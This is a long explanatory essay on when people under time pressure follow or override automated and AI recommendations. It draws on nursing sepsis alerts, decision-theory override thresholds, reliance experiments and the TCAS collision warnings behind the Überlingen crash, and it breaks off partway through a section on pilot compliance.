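# When people under pressure follow or override automated recommendations

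## The choice to follow or override a recommendation

Many people now get recommendations at work from a machine or a distant control room. This happens to pilots when a collision warning sounds, to judges when they set bail, and to software engineers when an AI agent asks to run a command. They are usually allowed to refuse. Whether they do depends partly on how good the advice is, but also on how much time they have, the consequences of waiting, and what will happen to them if they refuse and are wrong.

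Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, faced this choice when an alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, a runaway reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which she thought the algorithm did not take into account. But according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol once the system had flagged a patient, and Beebe needed a physician's approval to depart from it. The article also raises the question of whether hospitals should discipline nurses who decide wrongly. Beebe's choice depended on her confidence that the alert was wrong, the shortage of time, the need for approval and perhaps some personal risk, and hardly at all on her general trust in computers.

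Following a bad alert can also do harm. *Incident 1374* in the AI Incident Database, a public log of AI failures, concerns a sepsis alert at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. A nurse there reportedly said that the alert, purportedly AI-generated, prompted intravenous fluids for a dialysis patient whose kidneys could not clear the extra fluid. A clinician intervened and averted the harm.

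### Terms

A *recommendation* is an action or judgement that a machine or a remote centre proposes to a person who has authority to depart from it. That person is the *operator*, and any departure is an *override*, whether the operator rejects the recommendation, alters it or does the opposite. The *adherence rate* is the share of recommendations that operators follow, right or wrong. *Delay cost* is the loss from each unit of time spent checking or waiting. An *override penalty* is the personal burden of an override on the operator, such as paperwork, blame, lost pay or legal liability. Beebe's search for a physician would have involved both, since it took time from the patient and required effort from Beebe.

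*Over-reliance* means following recommendations that the operator should have overridden, given what she knew or could have checked in time. *Under-reliance* means overriding recommendations that she should have followed. Both terms describe behaviour, whatever its cause.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence, is one possible cause of over-reliance. In *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues applied the term to errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". These are either *errors of commission*, in which the operator acts on a wrong recommendation, or *errors of omission*, in which the operator misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

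Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a case of commission involving older cockpit automation rather than AI. Before some simulated flights, researchers reminded pilots that they had five other indicators of an engine fire besides the message on the crew-alerting display. Nearly all of the pilots then shut down an engine in response to a false message. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They skipped a check they knew and believed in, which is hard to explain without something like automation bias.

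*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines automation bias as the tendency of users to rely too heavily on AI systems. This definition treats automation bias as another name for over-reliance rather than as one of its causes. If every wrong acceptance is a bias, the obvious remedy is to train people to be more vigilant, but more vigilance would not have got Beebe her physician's signature.

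*Algorithm aversion*, a general preference for human judgement over an algorithm's even where the algorithm does better, can lead to under-reliance. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) list it with two other reasons why people depart from advice. People may have information that the algorithm lacks, or they may weigh the goals differently. An operator who overrides a recommendation because she knows more than the algorithm is not under-relying on it.

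### The limits of the adherence rate

Organisations can usually count how often their staff follow a system's recommendations, but a high rate doesn't necessarily mean blind trust, or a low one stubbornness.

People can follow an AI equally often and make very different numbers of correct decisions, as Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) demonstrate in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Their participants decided on 12 loan applications with the help of an AI that was right on eight of them. Someone who follows the eight correct recommendations and overrides the four wrong ones gets all 12 decisions right. Someone who follows the four wrong ones and four of the correct ones, and overrides the rest, gets only four right. Both have an adherence rate of 66.7%, which equals the AI's accuracy, so both look perfectly calibrated even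 though one scores 100% and the other 33.3%. In the 121-participant pilot, people who saw the AI's predicted profit or loss for each option tended to follow it more often, especially when it was wrong, which would look like an improvement to a manager who tracked only the adherence rate.

The rate at which people follow recommendations also includes cases where they would have made the same choice anyway. If a nurse was already going to start treatment, her compliance with the alert doesn't show how much she relies on it. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They say a person over-relies if that probability is higher than it would be for a rational decision-maker with the same information. They divide the shortfall in performance into reliance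 loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. A loan officer who follows the AI as often as she should, but on the wrong applications, has only discrimination loss, so telling her to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would not help.

Hospital data show that how often doctors override alerts can differ widely from how often they are right to do so. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of conventional, non-AI drug-safety alerts in prescribing software. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. In one intensive-care study, doctors overrode 93% of dose alerts, and reviewers judged 88.8% of the overrides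 appropriate. The 29.4% figure comes from Cho and colleagues' *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, in which doctors overrode 3,221 of 4,120 kidney-related alerts (78.2%), but only 85 of the 289 overrides the researchers examined were appropriate. The two studies differ in setting and criteria, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the study with the higher override rate also had a much larger share of appropriate overrides.

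These audits cover only overrides. They leave out wrong alerts that doctors obeyed, so they can reveal under-reliance but not over-reliance. The number of overrides also depends on how a study defines them. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* treats it as an override if a doctor accepts an alert and then enters the identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours. An earlier study by the same group counted only orders that the doctor left unchanged when the alert appeared.

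At work, nobody records what a nurse would have done without an alert. Laboratory researchers can record a person's own judgement by asking for it first, then showing the advice and asking again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this sequence to define over-reliance narrowly, as cases where a person starts with the right answer but switches after the AI gives wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 experiments that measured over- and under-reliance objectively. Of these, 20 used a multi-step procedure and 20 used novices.

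A deeper problem with scoring people by outcomes is that the same decision, made on the same information, can get different scores. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two loan applications with identical details and an identical AI recommendation. One borrower defaults and the other repays. An outcome-based score would count following the AI as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although no one could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to grade the strategy, so that reliance is appropriate if the AI could be *expected* to do better than the person. The definitions of over- and under-reliance above follow the same principle, which is why they refer to what the operator knew or could have checked in time. Judging whether the AI could be expected to do better still requires deciding how serious each kind of mistake is.

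### When overriding pays

The choice to follow or override a recommendation depends on which has the lower expected loss. Let p be the operator's probability that the recommendation is wrong. Following a wrong recommendation loses L, and overriding a right one loses M; both losses depend on the job. Two other terms depend on the operator's position in it. W is an extra penalty for an override that proves wrong, and K is the fixed burden of any override, right or wrong, such as filling in a form or finding a physician.

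An operator who follows loses L with probability p and otherwise loses nothing:

expected loss from following = p × L

An operator who overrides pays K whatever happens, and loses M + W on top if the recommendation was right:

expected loss from overriding = (1 − p) × (M + W) + K

Overriding pays when the first quantity is larger than the second. Collecting the terms in p gives the override threshold:

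**p > (M + W + K) / (L + M + W)**

Take some invented numbers, with L at 100 and M at 20. If the operator faces no penalties, the threshold is 20/120, or 17%. That is lower than most people would guess. It means she should override a recommendation that she considers 80% likely to be right. It also means that most overrides near the threshold will look foolish afterwards: out of six, five cost 20 each for nothing and the sixth saves 100. (With equal losses on both sides the threshold would be 50%, and the rule would reduce to Fok and Weld's, which is to go with whoever is likelier to be right.)

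Penalties move the threshold without changing anything about the patient, the loan or the aircraft.

| What the operator faces | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Only the losses of the job (L = 100, M = 20) | 20 / 120 | 17% |
| Also a penalty of 30 for a wrong override | 50 / 150 | 33% |
| Also a charge of 10 on every override | 60 / 150 | 40% |
| Also a penalty of 50 for following wrong advice | 60 / 200 | 30% |

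An operator in the third row who thinks there is a 30% chance that the recommendation is wrong has an expected loss of 30 if she follows it and 45 if she overrides it, so she follows it. The organisation's expected loss is also 30 if she follows it, but only 14 if she overrides it. Whenever she puts the chance of error between 17% and 40%, she follows advice that her employer would want her to override. She has judged the probabilities correctly and has no automation bias, so training her to distrust the machine would not address the problem.

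The gap is a little smaller if K also represents a loss to the organisation, such as the time someone spends reading the form and the time the physician could have spent with other patients. If all 10 points of K are a loss to the organisation, its own threshold is 30/120, or 25%.

W and K also affect confident operators differently. W applies only to wrong overrides, so it hardly matters to an operator who is nearly certain that the machine has erred, but K still applies to her in full. Once K is as large as L, overriding is never better than following the recommendation, even if she is 100% sure that the machine has erred. This is relevant to Beebe's case because she had no doubt about the alert, and a required approval is a form of K.

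Meyer (2024) argues in *Doing AI* that when a system rarely fails, the person in charge will approve nearly everything, and that contradicting the system and causing a failure "will very likely have negative consequences for the person". Meyer does not measure how common such penalties are, and adds that little is known about how people decide in these roles.

An organisation can lower the threshold by penalising people who follow wrong advice. In the formula, the new penalty adds to L, and a penalty of 50 lowers the threshold from 40% to 30%. Returning it to 17% would take a penalty of 210, more than twice the harm. Long before that point, the operator is in what Meyer calls a "no-win situation", where she can suffer for either choice. Removing W and K also returns the threshold to 17%, without threatening anyone with a penalty.

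This assumes that the operator cares about the job's losses as much as her own. If she cares only half as much, L and M fall to 50 and 10 for her, W and K stay the same, and the threshold rises from 40% to 56%.

### What a check is worth

Besides following or overriding the recommendation, the operator can often check it first, for example by reading the other engine instruments, examining the patient, or running a test. A check can improve the decision, but the harm from delay limits how long the check can take.

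If the operator in the earlier example faces no penalties and p is 10%, following the recommendation has an expected loss of 10 and overriding it has one of 18, so without a check she should follow. A perfect check would eliminate the expected loss of 10, because she would override whenever the recommendation was wrong, and only then. If each second of delay adds a loss of 1, the check is worthwhile only if it takes less than ten seconds. A check that catches 60% of wrong recommendations and never flags a right one as wrong is worthwhile only if it takes less than six.

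At p = 1%, even a perfect check is worth only one second of delay. An operator who accepts the output of such a reliable system without checking may look complacent on video but be making the right choice. The value of checking peaks at about 17 seconds at the threshold, then falls, because an operator who strongly suspects an error can override without checking. A hard deadline is more restrictive than a fixed loss per second, because a 20-second check has no value to someone with 15 seconds left, whatever is at stake. Experiments on time pressure vary this deadline directly.

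Override penalties also distort checking. At p = 30%, an operator without penalties should spend at most 14 seconds on a perfect check, because that is all it would save compared with overriding outright. With the penalties of 30 and 10 from the table, the same check is worth 27 seconds to her, because it now protects her as well as the patient. In a real emergency, the patient could therefore wait up to 13 seconds longer.

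Designers can make recommendations easier to check, but the usual method, adding explanations, seems not to work very well. Fok and Weld concluded that explanations help people who decide with AI advice only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer. In their example, a person who is told only that a maze has a route through it must solve the maze or trust the answer, but if the AI highlights the route, she can quickly trace it. Only five of the 29 comparisons in their survey showed explanations helping a person and an AI together do better than either alone, and in all five the explanation allowed verification. Most of the other explanations described which factors had weighed in the AI's prediction, which does not tell the person whether it is right. Even the maze explanation allows only partial verification, since a highlighted route that runs through a wall does not prove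 that no route exists.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies only once an operator has noticed a recommendation and is weighing it, so it doesn't cover errors of omission, in which there is nothing to follow or override. It also assumes that the operator has attention to spare. A 2026 Scientific American article describes Beebe's experience with BioButton, a chest sensor worn by patients on her hospital's bone marrow transplant unit. The sensor flagged changes in vital signs without giving specifics, and Beebe often followed up alarms that led nowhere while keeping an eye on the patients who worried her. Each check may have seemed to take little effort, but together they used up attention that the next patient needed.

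People can also follow or override a recommendation out of habit, without weighing it. In Cho and colleagues' data, 40 prescribers received almost half of the kidney alerts and overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among colleagues who saw fewer. It is unclear from the override rate whether they had learned which alerts to ignore or had stopped reading them. Habit can also lead people to accept recommendations, particularly those that take effect unless somebody objects.

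Skill matters because it determines how much effort a check takes and how much it catches. Inside Science reported on an experiment in which Casner and his team gave 16 pilots simple instrument failures in a simulator. The pilots were good at noticing that something was wrong but poor at working out what it was. Casner's team attributed this to an erosion of cognitive skills and recommended more practice. The cockpit automation was of an older kind, but the mechanism also applies to other automation. Operators who follow a recommendation without checking it get no practice at checking, so their later checks take longer and catch less.

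The operator's belief, p, may be badly wrong. Suppose a condition affects one patient in a hundred, and an alarm detects 90% of real cases but also sounds for 10% of healthy patients. Out of 1,000 patients, it sounds for 9 who have the condition and 99 who don't, so about 92% of its alarms are false. Many people would estimate around 10%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* examines how this mistake, known as base-rate neglect, combines with reliance on AI. The alarm's designers also influence what p should be. As *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* explains for aircraft conflict warnings, the threshold they choose determines the mix of misses and false alerts, and therefore the p that a well-informed operator ought to hold.

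Experience does not always correct a wrong p. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision-maker finds out whether the machine was right only when she acts, for instance by taking a biopsy. Even a perfectly rational decision-maker can then fail to learn how good the machine is and continue indefinitely to overrule it some of the time. An observer would find it hard to tell her from someone with algorithm aversion.

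## Experiments on time pressure, effort and accountability

A deadline limits how much an operator can check and worsens her own judgement. Both effects should make her more likely to follow the recommendation. Experimenters have tested this, mostly with students or paid online participants and simulated aids, with conflicting results. Some found that people under time pressure follow machines more and perform better as a result, while others found only that they perform worse.

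### Opposite results from similar tasks

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, asked people to find targets in a simulated drone task with help from an older kind of diagnostic automation. Participants who were short of time depended on the aid more, which improved overall results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

More surprisingly, Rice and Keller found the same year that time pressure seemed to improve decisions made with a highly reliable aid. People with enough time tended to ignore the aid and did worse than it would have done alone, while those under time pressure tended to comply and matched or beat it. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) summarises these findings.

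Rieger and Manzey (2020) found no such benefit in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*. Their participants inspected X-rays of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds, some without help and others with an aid of high or low reliability. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before the inspection, and time pressure harmed performance with or without the aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection, and time pressure harmed performance only among people without the aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

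These findings are easier to reconcile with a little arithmetic. Take a yes-or-no decision in which a person working alone is right with probability h, and the aid is right with probability a. When they disagree, she adopts the aid's answer with probability f, which is what Guo and colleagues call reliance. If she gives way to right and wrong advice equally often, then:

**joint accuracy = h + f × (a − h)**

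Time pressure lowers a person's accuracy when working alone (h) and may raise the share of disagreements in which they give way to the aid (f), so joint accuracy can rise or fall. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time, and a person who is right 80% of the time alone gives way in 30% of disagreements. Their joint accuracy is 84.5%. If a deadline cuts the person's own accuracy to 70%, they have to give way in 58% of disagreements to get back to 84.5%. If f rose only from 30% to 50%, an experimenter would correctly report both that time pressure made people rely on the aid more and that it made their decisions worse.

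When the aid is less accurate than the person, following it more often lowers accuracy, as happened with Rice and colleagues' unreliable aid. When the two are about equally accurate, following the aid more often makes little difference. This may be why *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* found that time pressure helped less with targets that were easy to find, since people can find those without an aid.

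The formula also shows why it is hard to be more accurate than a good aid. If f is the same for right and wrong advice, joint accuracy cannot exceed the aid's own. To do better, a person has to defer to the aid more often when it is right than when it is wrong, and 4.5 seconds with an X-ray may not be enough to tell right advice from wrong.

### More disagreement or more reliance?

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) report enough data in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* to estimate f. They asked 129 online participants whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the output of a simulated facial recognition system, then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. Hua and colleagues had truthfully told them that the system would be right on 92.3%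 of pairs.

Participants with less time changed their answers more often and gained more accuracy from the system's help. Hua and colleagues describe this as greater reliance. They also point out that these participants made more mistakes at first, so they disagreed with the system more often. The second column below is worked back from the published averages, and the last column applies the formula.

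| Viewing time | Right before advice | Right after advice | Answers changed | Implied f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 50% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 51% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 49% |

On this estimate, people switched to the system's answer in about half of their disagreements with it, however long they had looked at the faces. They changed more answers under time pressure almost entirely because they disagreed with the system more often. The estimate is rough because it assumes that people were equally likely to accept right and wrong advice, but it suggests that the time limit affected how well they judged the faces more than how willing they were to accept the system's advice.

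Hua and colleagues also predicted that people under more time pressure would accept more of the system's errors. On the pairs that the system got wrong, accuracy fell by 44% after its advice in the two-second condition and by 31% in the ten-second condition. The difference was in the predicted direction but was not significant. Each condition included only two pairs that the system got wrong, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

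Participants would have done best to adopt every one of the system's verdicts, including the wrong ones. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time, and they were right only 74% of the time even when they said they were "definitely" sure of their first answer. Accepting the system's errors was therefore not over-reliance in the sense used here. Their main failing was under-reliance, which lowered their accuracy by more than 12 percentage points at every viewing time.

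Hua and colleagues had run an earlier version with a different face test, which showed the same pattern, but the result was not significant. They think participants did too well on that test without help for the system to add much. In pathology, by contrast, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that participants gave modestly but significantly more weight to AI advice under time pressure, with the weight rising from 0.48 to 0.54.

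### What following saves in time

None of this accounts for speed, which is often the reason for having an aid. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) measured both speed and accuracy in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants used on-screen logical rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior but workable one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. A workable medicine earned half a point, so the AI's average score was 0.70. Some participants saw the recommendation along with the question, some saw it only after answering, some got a mixture, and some had no AI. On-screen timers added time pressure by allowing 60 seconds per patient, but they did not cut anyone off.

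In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without timers. When the recommendation came first, they agreed with bad or inferior advice 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, but the difference was not significant. However, people who had worked with timers kept working hurriedly after the timers were removed. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 316 people, each of whom had timers either throughout or not at all. This time the increase was significant. Experiments in which the same people work both with and without time pressure, such as Rieger and Manzey's, may thus understate its effect.

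Whether the extra agreement was a mistake depends on how much harm a delay does. In the timed blocks of the first experiment, people who saw the recommendation first took an average of 39 seconds and scored 0.72 points per patient. People who answered first took 56 seconds and scored 0.75. Over ten minutes, the first group would score about 11 points and the second about 8. People with no AI would have scored about 8.6, so asking for an independent answer first used up all the time that the AI could have saved. Answering first would be a poor choice in a crowded emergency room, but a reasonable one for a doctor with a single patient and no hurry.

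Swaroop and colleagues' measure of over-reliance is also broader than the one used here. They count every case in which a person gave the same suboptimal answer as the AI, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone or chose a workable medicine to get to the next patient.

According to Swaroop and colleagues, Cao and colleagues found that time pressure could either raise or lower people's reliance on advice they received after giving a first answer, depending on the task and at what stage the pressure began.

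### When people follow the wrong advice

Time pressure can also make people worse at telling good advice from bad. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. People working alone are right only about 55% of the time on this task. Participants answered, saw an AI's advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, and did not tell participants how accurate it was.

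Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules. The first paid 50 cents for a correct answer. The second also took away 80 cents for a wrong one. The third paid the 50 cents only for a correct answer given within 30 seconds.

The time limit allowed 30 seconds per review, but people took only about 20, compared with 30 under the other rules. Among those who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT, time pressure significantly reduced both the share of mistakes they corrected after right advice and the share of right answers they kept after wrong advice. So they followed good advice less and bad advice more, which Guo and colleagues would call discrimination loss.

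The threat of losing money did not help either. Haduong and Smith had expected it to make people use the advice more carefully, but under the threat, people who saw no explanation kept 6% fewer of their right answers when the advice was wrong, and those who saw ChatGPT's explanations kept 8% fewer. The penalty was the same for mistakes from following the advice and from overriding it, so it gave people no reason to favour either. It did give them a reason to try harder, but they spent no longer on each review. More effort might not have helped much, because most people do little better than chance on this task.

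There is less evidence from longer and more open-ended work. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people use an older planning aid to match missiles to missions in a simulated strike-planning exercise. Participants used the automation more often when time got short, but their strategies did not change significantly.

*Offloading Score* (2026) describes a newer experiment in which people built web applications with any AI tools they liked. Twenty had one hour and twenty had four. The experiment was meant to validate a new measure of reliance, which would pass if it gave the one-hour group higher scores. *Offloading Score* justifies this test by citing "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance, including the experiments by Swaroop, by Haduong and Smith, and by Hua, but the results of those experiments are much more mixed. Because the test assumes that time pressure increases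 reliance, higher scores in the one-hour group also couldn't count as independent evidence that it does.

### When correcting takes effort

People with plenty of time may still follow a recommendation because overriding it is more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 online participants, who checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the suggestions and included deliberate errors. Each participant checked ten tables. Only the last seven counted, and four of those had wrong suggestions. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while the others also had to type in the right one. Typing a number adds very little work, but it is a pure example of K, the fixed burden that applies to every override and never to acceptance.

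People who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections, as the formula for the override threshold predicts. They accepted more wrong suggestions but wrongly changed fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and this small advantage disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for other differences between participants.

Making overrides take more effort did not make people worse at oversight on this task, although Beck and colleagues emphasise in their abstract the wrong suggestions that people accepted. People had also been overriding some right suggestions, including one that only 21% of them accepted because recognising it as right took specialist knowledge of emissions accounting. The extra effort discouraged those mistakes too. The result would be much worse in a job where one missed error does as much harm as five needless overrides, even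 if the accuracy figure stayed the same.

Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%, but money again made no difference to how well they did. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or that people were already doing their best. The pattern of errors supports the last explanation, because the errors people missed most were those they needed more knowledge, not more effort, to find. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules on which emissions count.

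Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among participants who had answered a survey on the subject a week earlier, those more favourable towards AI and automation accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. Most of the suggestions in this experiment were wrong, which favoured sceptics. With Hua and colleagues' 92.3% accurate system, the same scepticism would have reduced accuracy.

### Limited attention

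An operator can run short of attention even when each check is easy. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on older, non-AI automation, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

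The aid gave six instructions that the other instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six. The aid also failed to announce six other events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 among students without it. Students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time, so overestimating its accuracy doesn't explain these errors.

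The aid was still useful on balance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, and those without it to about 84. But the students with the aid steered no better than the others, so much of the attention they saved when they stopped watching the gauges seems to have been wasted rather than put into steering.

*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2023) offers a theory of how someone with limited attention should use a machine. In the model, gathering information takes mental effort, and a rational decision-maker chooses how much to gather. The machine provides part of the information without any effort on her part. This always improves her overall accuracy, though it can make one kind of error, such as false alarms, more common. It can also lead her to work harder when she is most short of attention, for instance under time pressure, because a decision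 that was hopeless without help may become worth some effort once the machine has dealt with part of it.

The experiments only partly fit the model. Skitka's students and Hua's participants did become more accurate overall, and the students made more errors of one kind. But in Rice and colleagues' experiment, time pressure made people depend more on an unreliable aid, which lowered their performance. The model does not cover that case because its machine gives information that is incomplete but never false. There is also some evidence against the prediction about effort. Hua and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people with an aid searched medical images less under time pressure, whereas the model allows for more searching.

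### Accountability

If people skip checks they could easily make, holding them responsible for the result might help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied this in the 1990s with simulated flight tasks and older cockpit automation. Their results depend on whether accountability means the responsibility the experimenters imposed or the responsibility the participants felt.

Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect on their performance. But in the two experiments in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, one with students and one with commercial pilots, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to verify it and made significantly fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also found less automation bias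 among people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance.

Careful pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without the feeling causing the checks, so this does not show that an airline can reduce errors by making its pilots feel more accountable. Random assignment would test whether the feeling causes the checks, and in Mosier and colleagues' experiment the accountability that the researchers imposed had no measurable effect. Perhaps professional pilots already feel responsible for their aircraft, so a researcher's instructions add little.

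Imposed accountability seems to have worked better on students. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports on 52 undergraduates who identified friend and foe in simulated combat, with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the experimenters had made accountable. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins also cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability improves performance, but notes that most research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people.

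Which errors people must answer for also matters. For the operator in the earlier example, who loses 100 by following a wrong recommendation and 20 by overriding a right one, a perfect check is worth 10 seconds when the chance of error is 10%. A personal penalty of 50 for any wrong decision raises this to 15 seconds, so she has more reason to look at the gauges. If the penalty applies only to wrong overrides, the check is still worth 10 seconds, but her override threshold rises from 17% to 41%, which gives her much more reason to follow the recommendation.

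## Airline pilots and collision warnings

When the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns airline pilots about another aircraft, they have about five seconds to start the manoeuvre it announces. The rules allow them to refuse in very few cases, but radar recordings suggest that they fly only about half of these manoeuvres correctly.

TCAS is rule-based automation, so these results are not about AI tools, such as those that may one day help crews decide where to divert.

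### From warning to manoeuvre

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. Equipment on each aircraft interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft to find their distance and altitude. It uses the closing speed and vertical speeds of two aircraft to estimate how soon they will be closest and how much height will separate them then. If the gap looks too small, the crew first gets a traffic advisory, which suggests no manoeuvre but gives them time to look for the other aircraft and prepare.

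If the danger persists, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. A voice announces "Climb, climb", "Descend, descend" or "Level off, level off", and the instruments mark which vertical speeds to fly and which to avoid. The advisories concern only vertical movement. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate by radio to avoid sending both the same way. The units reassess the situation every second and may strengthen, weaken or reverse the first advisory.

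The calculation assumes that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds, then accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity until the aircraft is climbing or descending at the required 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. With 25 seconds' warning, a pilot in level flight who responds as assumed will have climbed or descended about 460 feet by the time the two aircraft are closest. If she takes ten seconds to start instead of five, she will have moved only about 335 feet. The calculation assumes that she responds to any later change to the advisory within 2.5 seconds.

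Pilots must follow an advisory even when it contradicts a controller, according to *Resolution advisories* (2025) from BAZL, the Swiss civil aviation office. *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a safety study by EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, sets out the exceptions. A pilot may deviate from an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or proximity to the ground take priority over it. International rules make no exception for seeing the other aircraft, but American rules let a pilot disregard an advisory if she definitely has the other aircraft in sight and can keep clear of it.

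The formula for the override threshold helps explain why the rule is so strict. Following an unnecessary advisory usually means a deviation of a few hundred feet and some inconvenience, whereas overriding a necessary one can kill everyone on two aircraft. If the expected loss from a wrong override is even 100 times the loss from a needless manoeuvre, the pilot should override only when she is more than 99% sure that the advisory is wrong, and she can rarely become that sure in five seconds.

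### Two sources of guidance at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision warning system, TCAS, issued an instruction to climb to the Tupolev's crew and an instruction to descend to the Boeing's.

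The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS advisory to descend. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that their TCAS advisory was to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who did not know about either advisory, repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided about 36 seconds after the first advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

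The Tupolev's crew could not follow either the controller or TCAS without overriding the other. They had some reason to choose the controller, who had a view of the surrounding traffic and whom pilots normally have to obey. German investigators found that the rules on TCAS at the time were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now give TCAS precedence over the controller.

The formula for the override threshold treats the quality of a recommendation as fixed, but at Überlingen the Tupolev crew's override made the Boeing crew's recommendation wrong. The Boeing's advisory to descend was sound only if the Tupolev climbed. A pilot who overrides a coordinated advisory increases the danger to people who are following theirs, even if her own judgement is good. This is the best argument for a nearly absolute rule that pilots follow these advisories, but it doesn't apply to most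 other recommendations people receive at work.

Engineers also changed the software. According to EUROCONTROL, the 1999 version of TCAS could fail to reverse an advisory when two aircraft were both climbing or both descending and stayed within 100 feet of each other in height, for instance because one crew was following a controller. Version 7.1 can detect that a crew is not responding correctly and reverse both advisories. It reverses them only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the aircraft are closest to each other. At Überlingen, that would have left about 22 seconds in which a reversal was possible.

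### How often pilots follow advisories

Resolution advisories are rare. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, put the rate in core European airspace at one per 6,567 flight hours, so many pilots go years without one. To see how pilots respond, they used radar recordings covering 12 months and more than nine million flight hours. An aircraft's transponder reports each advisory to the ground, so the researchers could compare what TCAS advised with how the aircraft then moved.

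Michalski and Drozdowski report their full results in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Eurocontrol, 2022). They left out advisories that lasted less than eight seconds, since pilots might not have had time to respond. That left 1,176 first advisories, of which they could assess 1,032. They could not assess the other 144 because pilots only had to avoid certain vertical speeds, and the radar messages did not include the limits.

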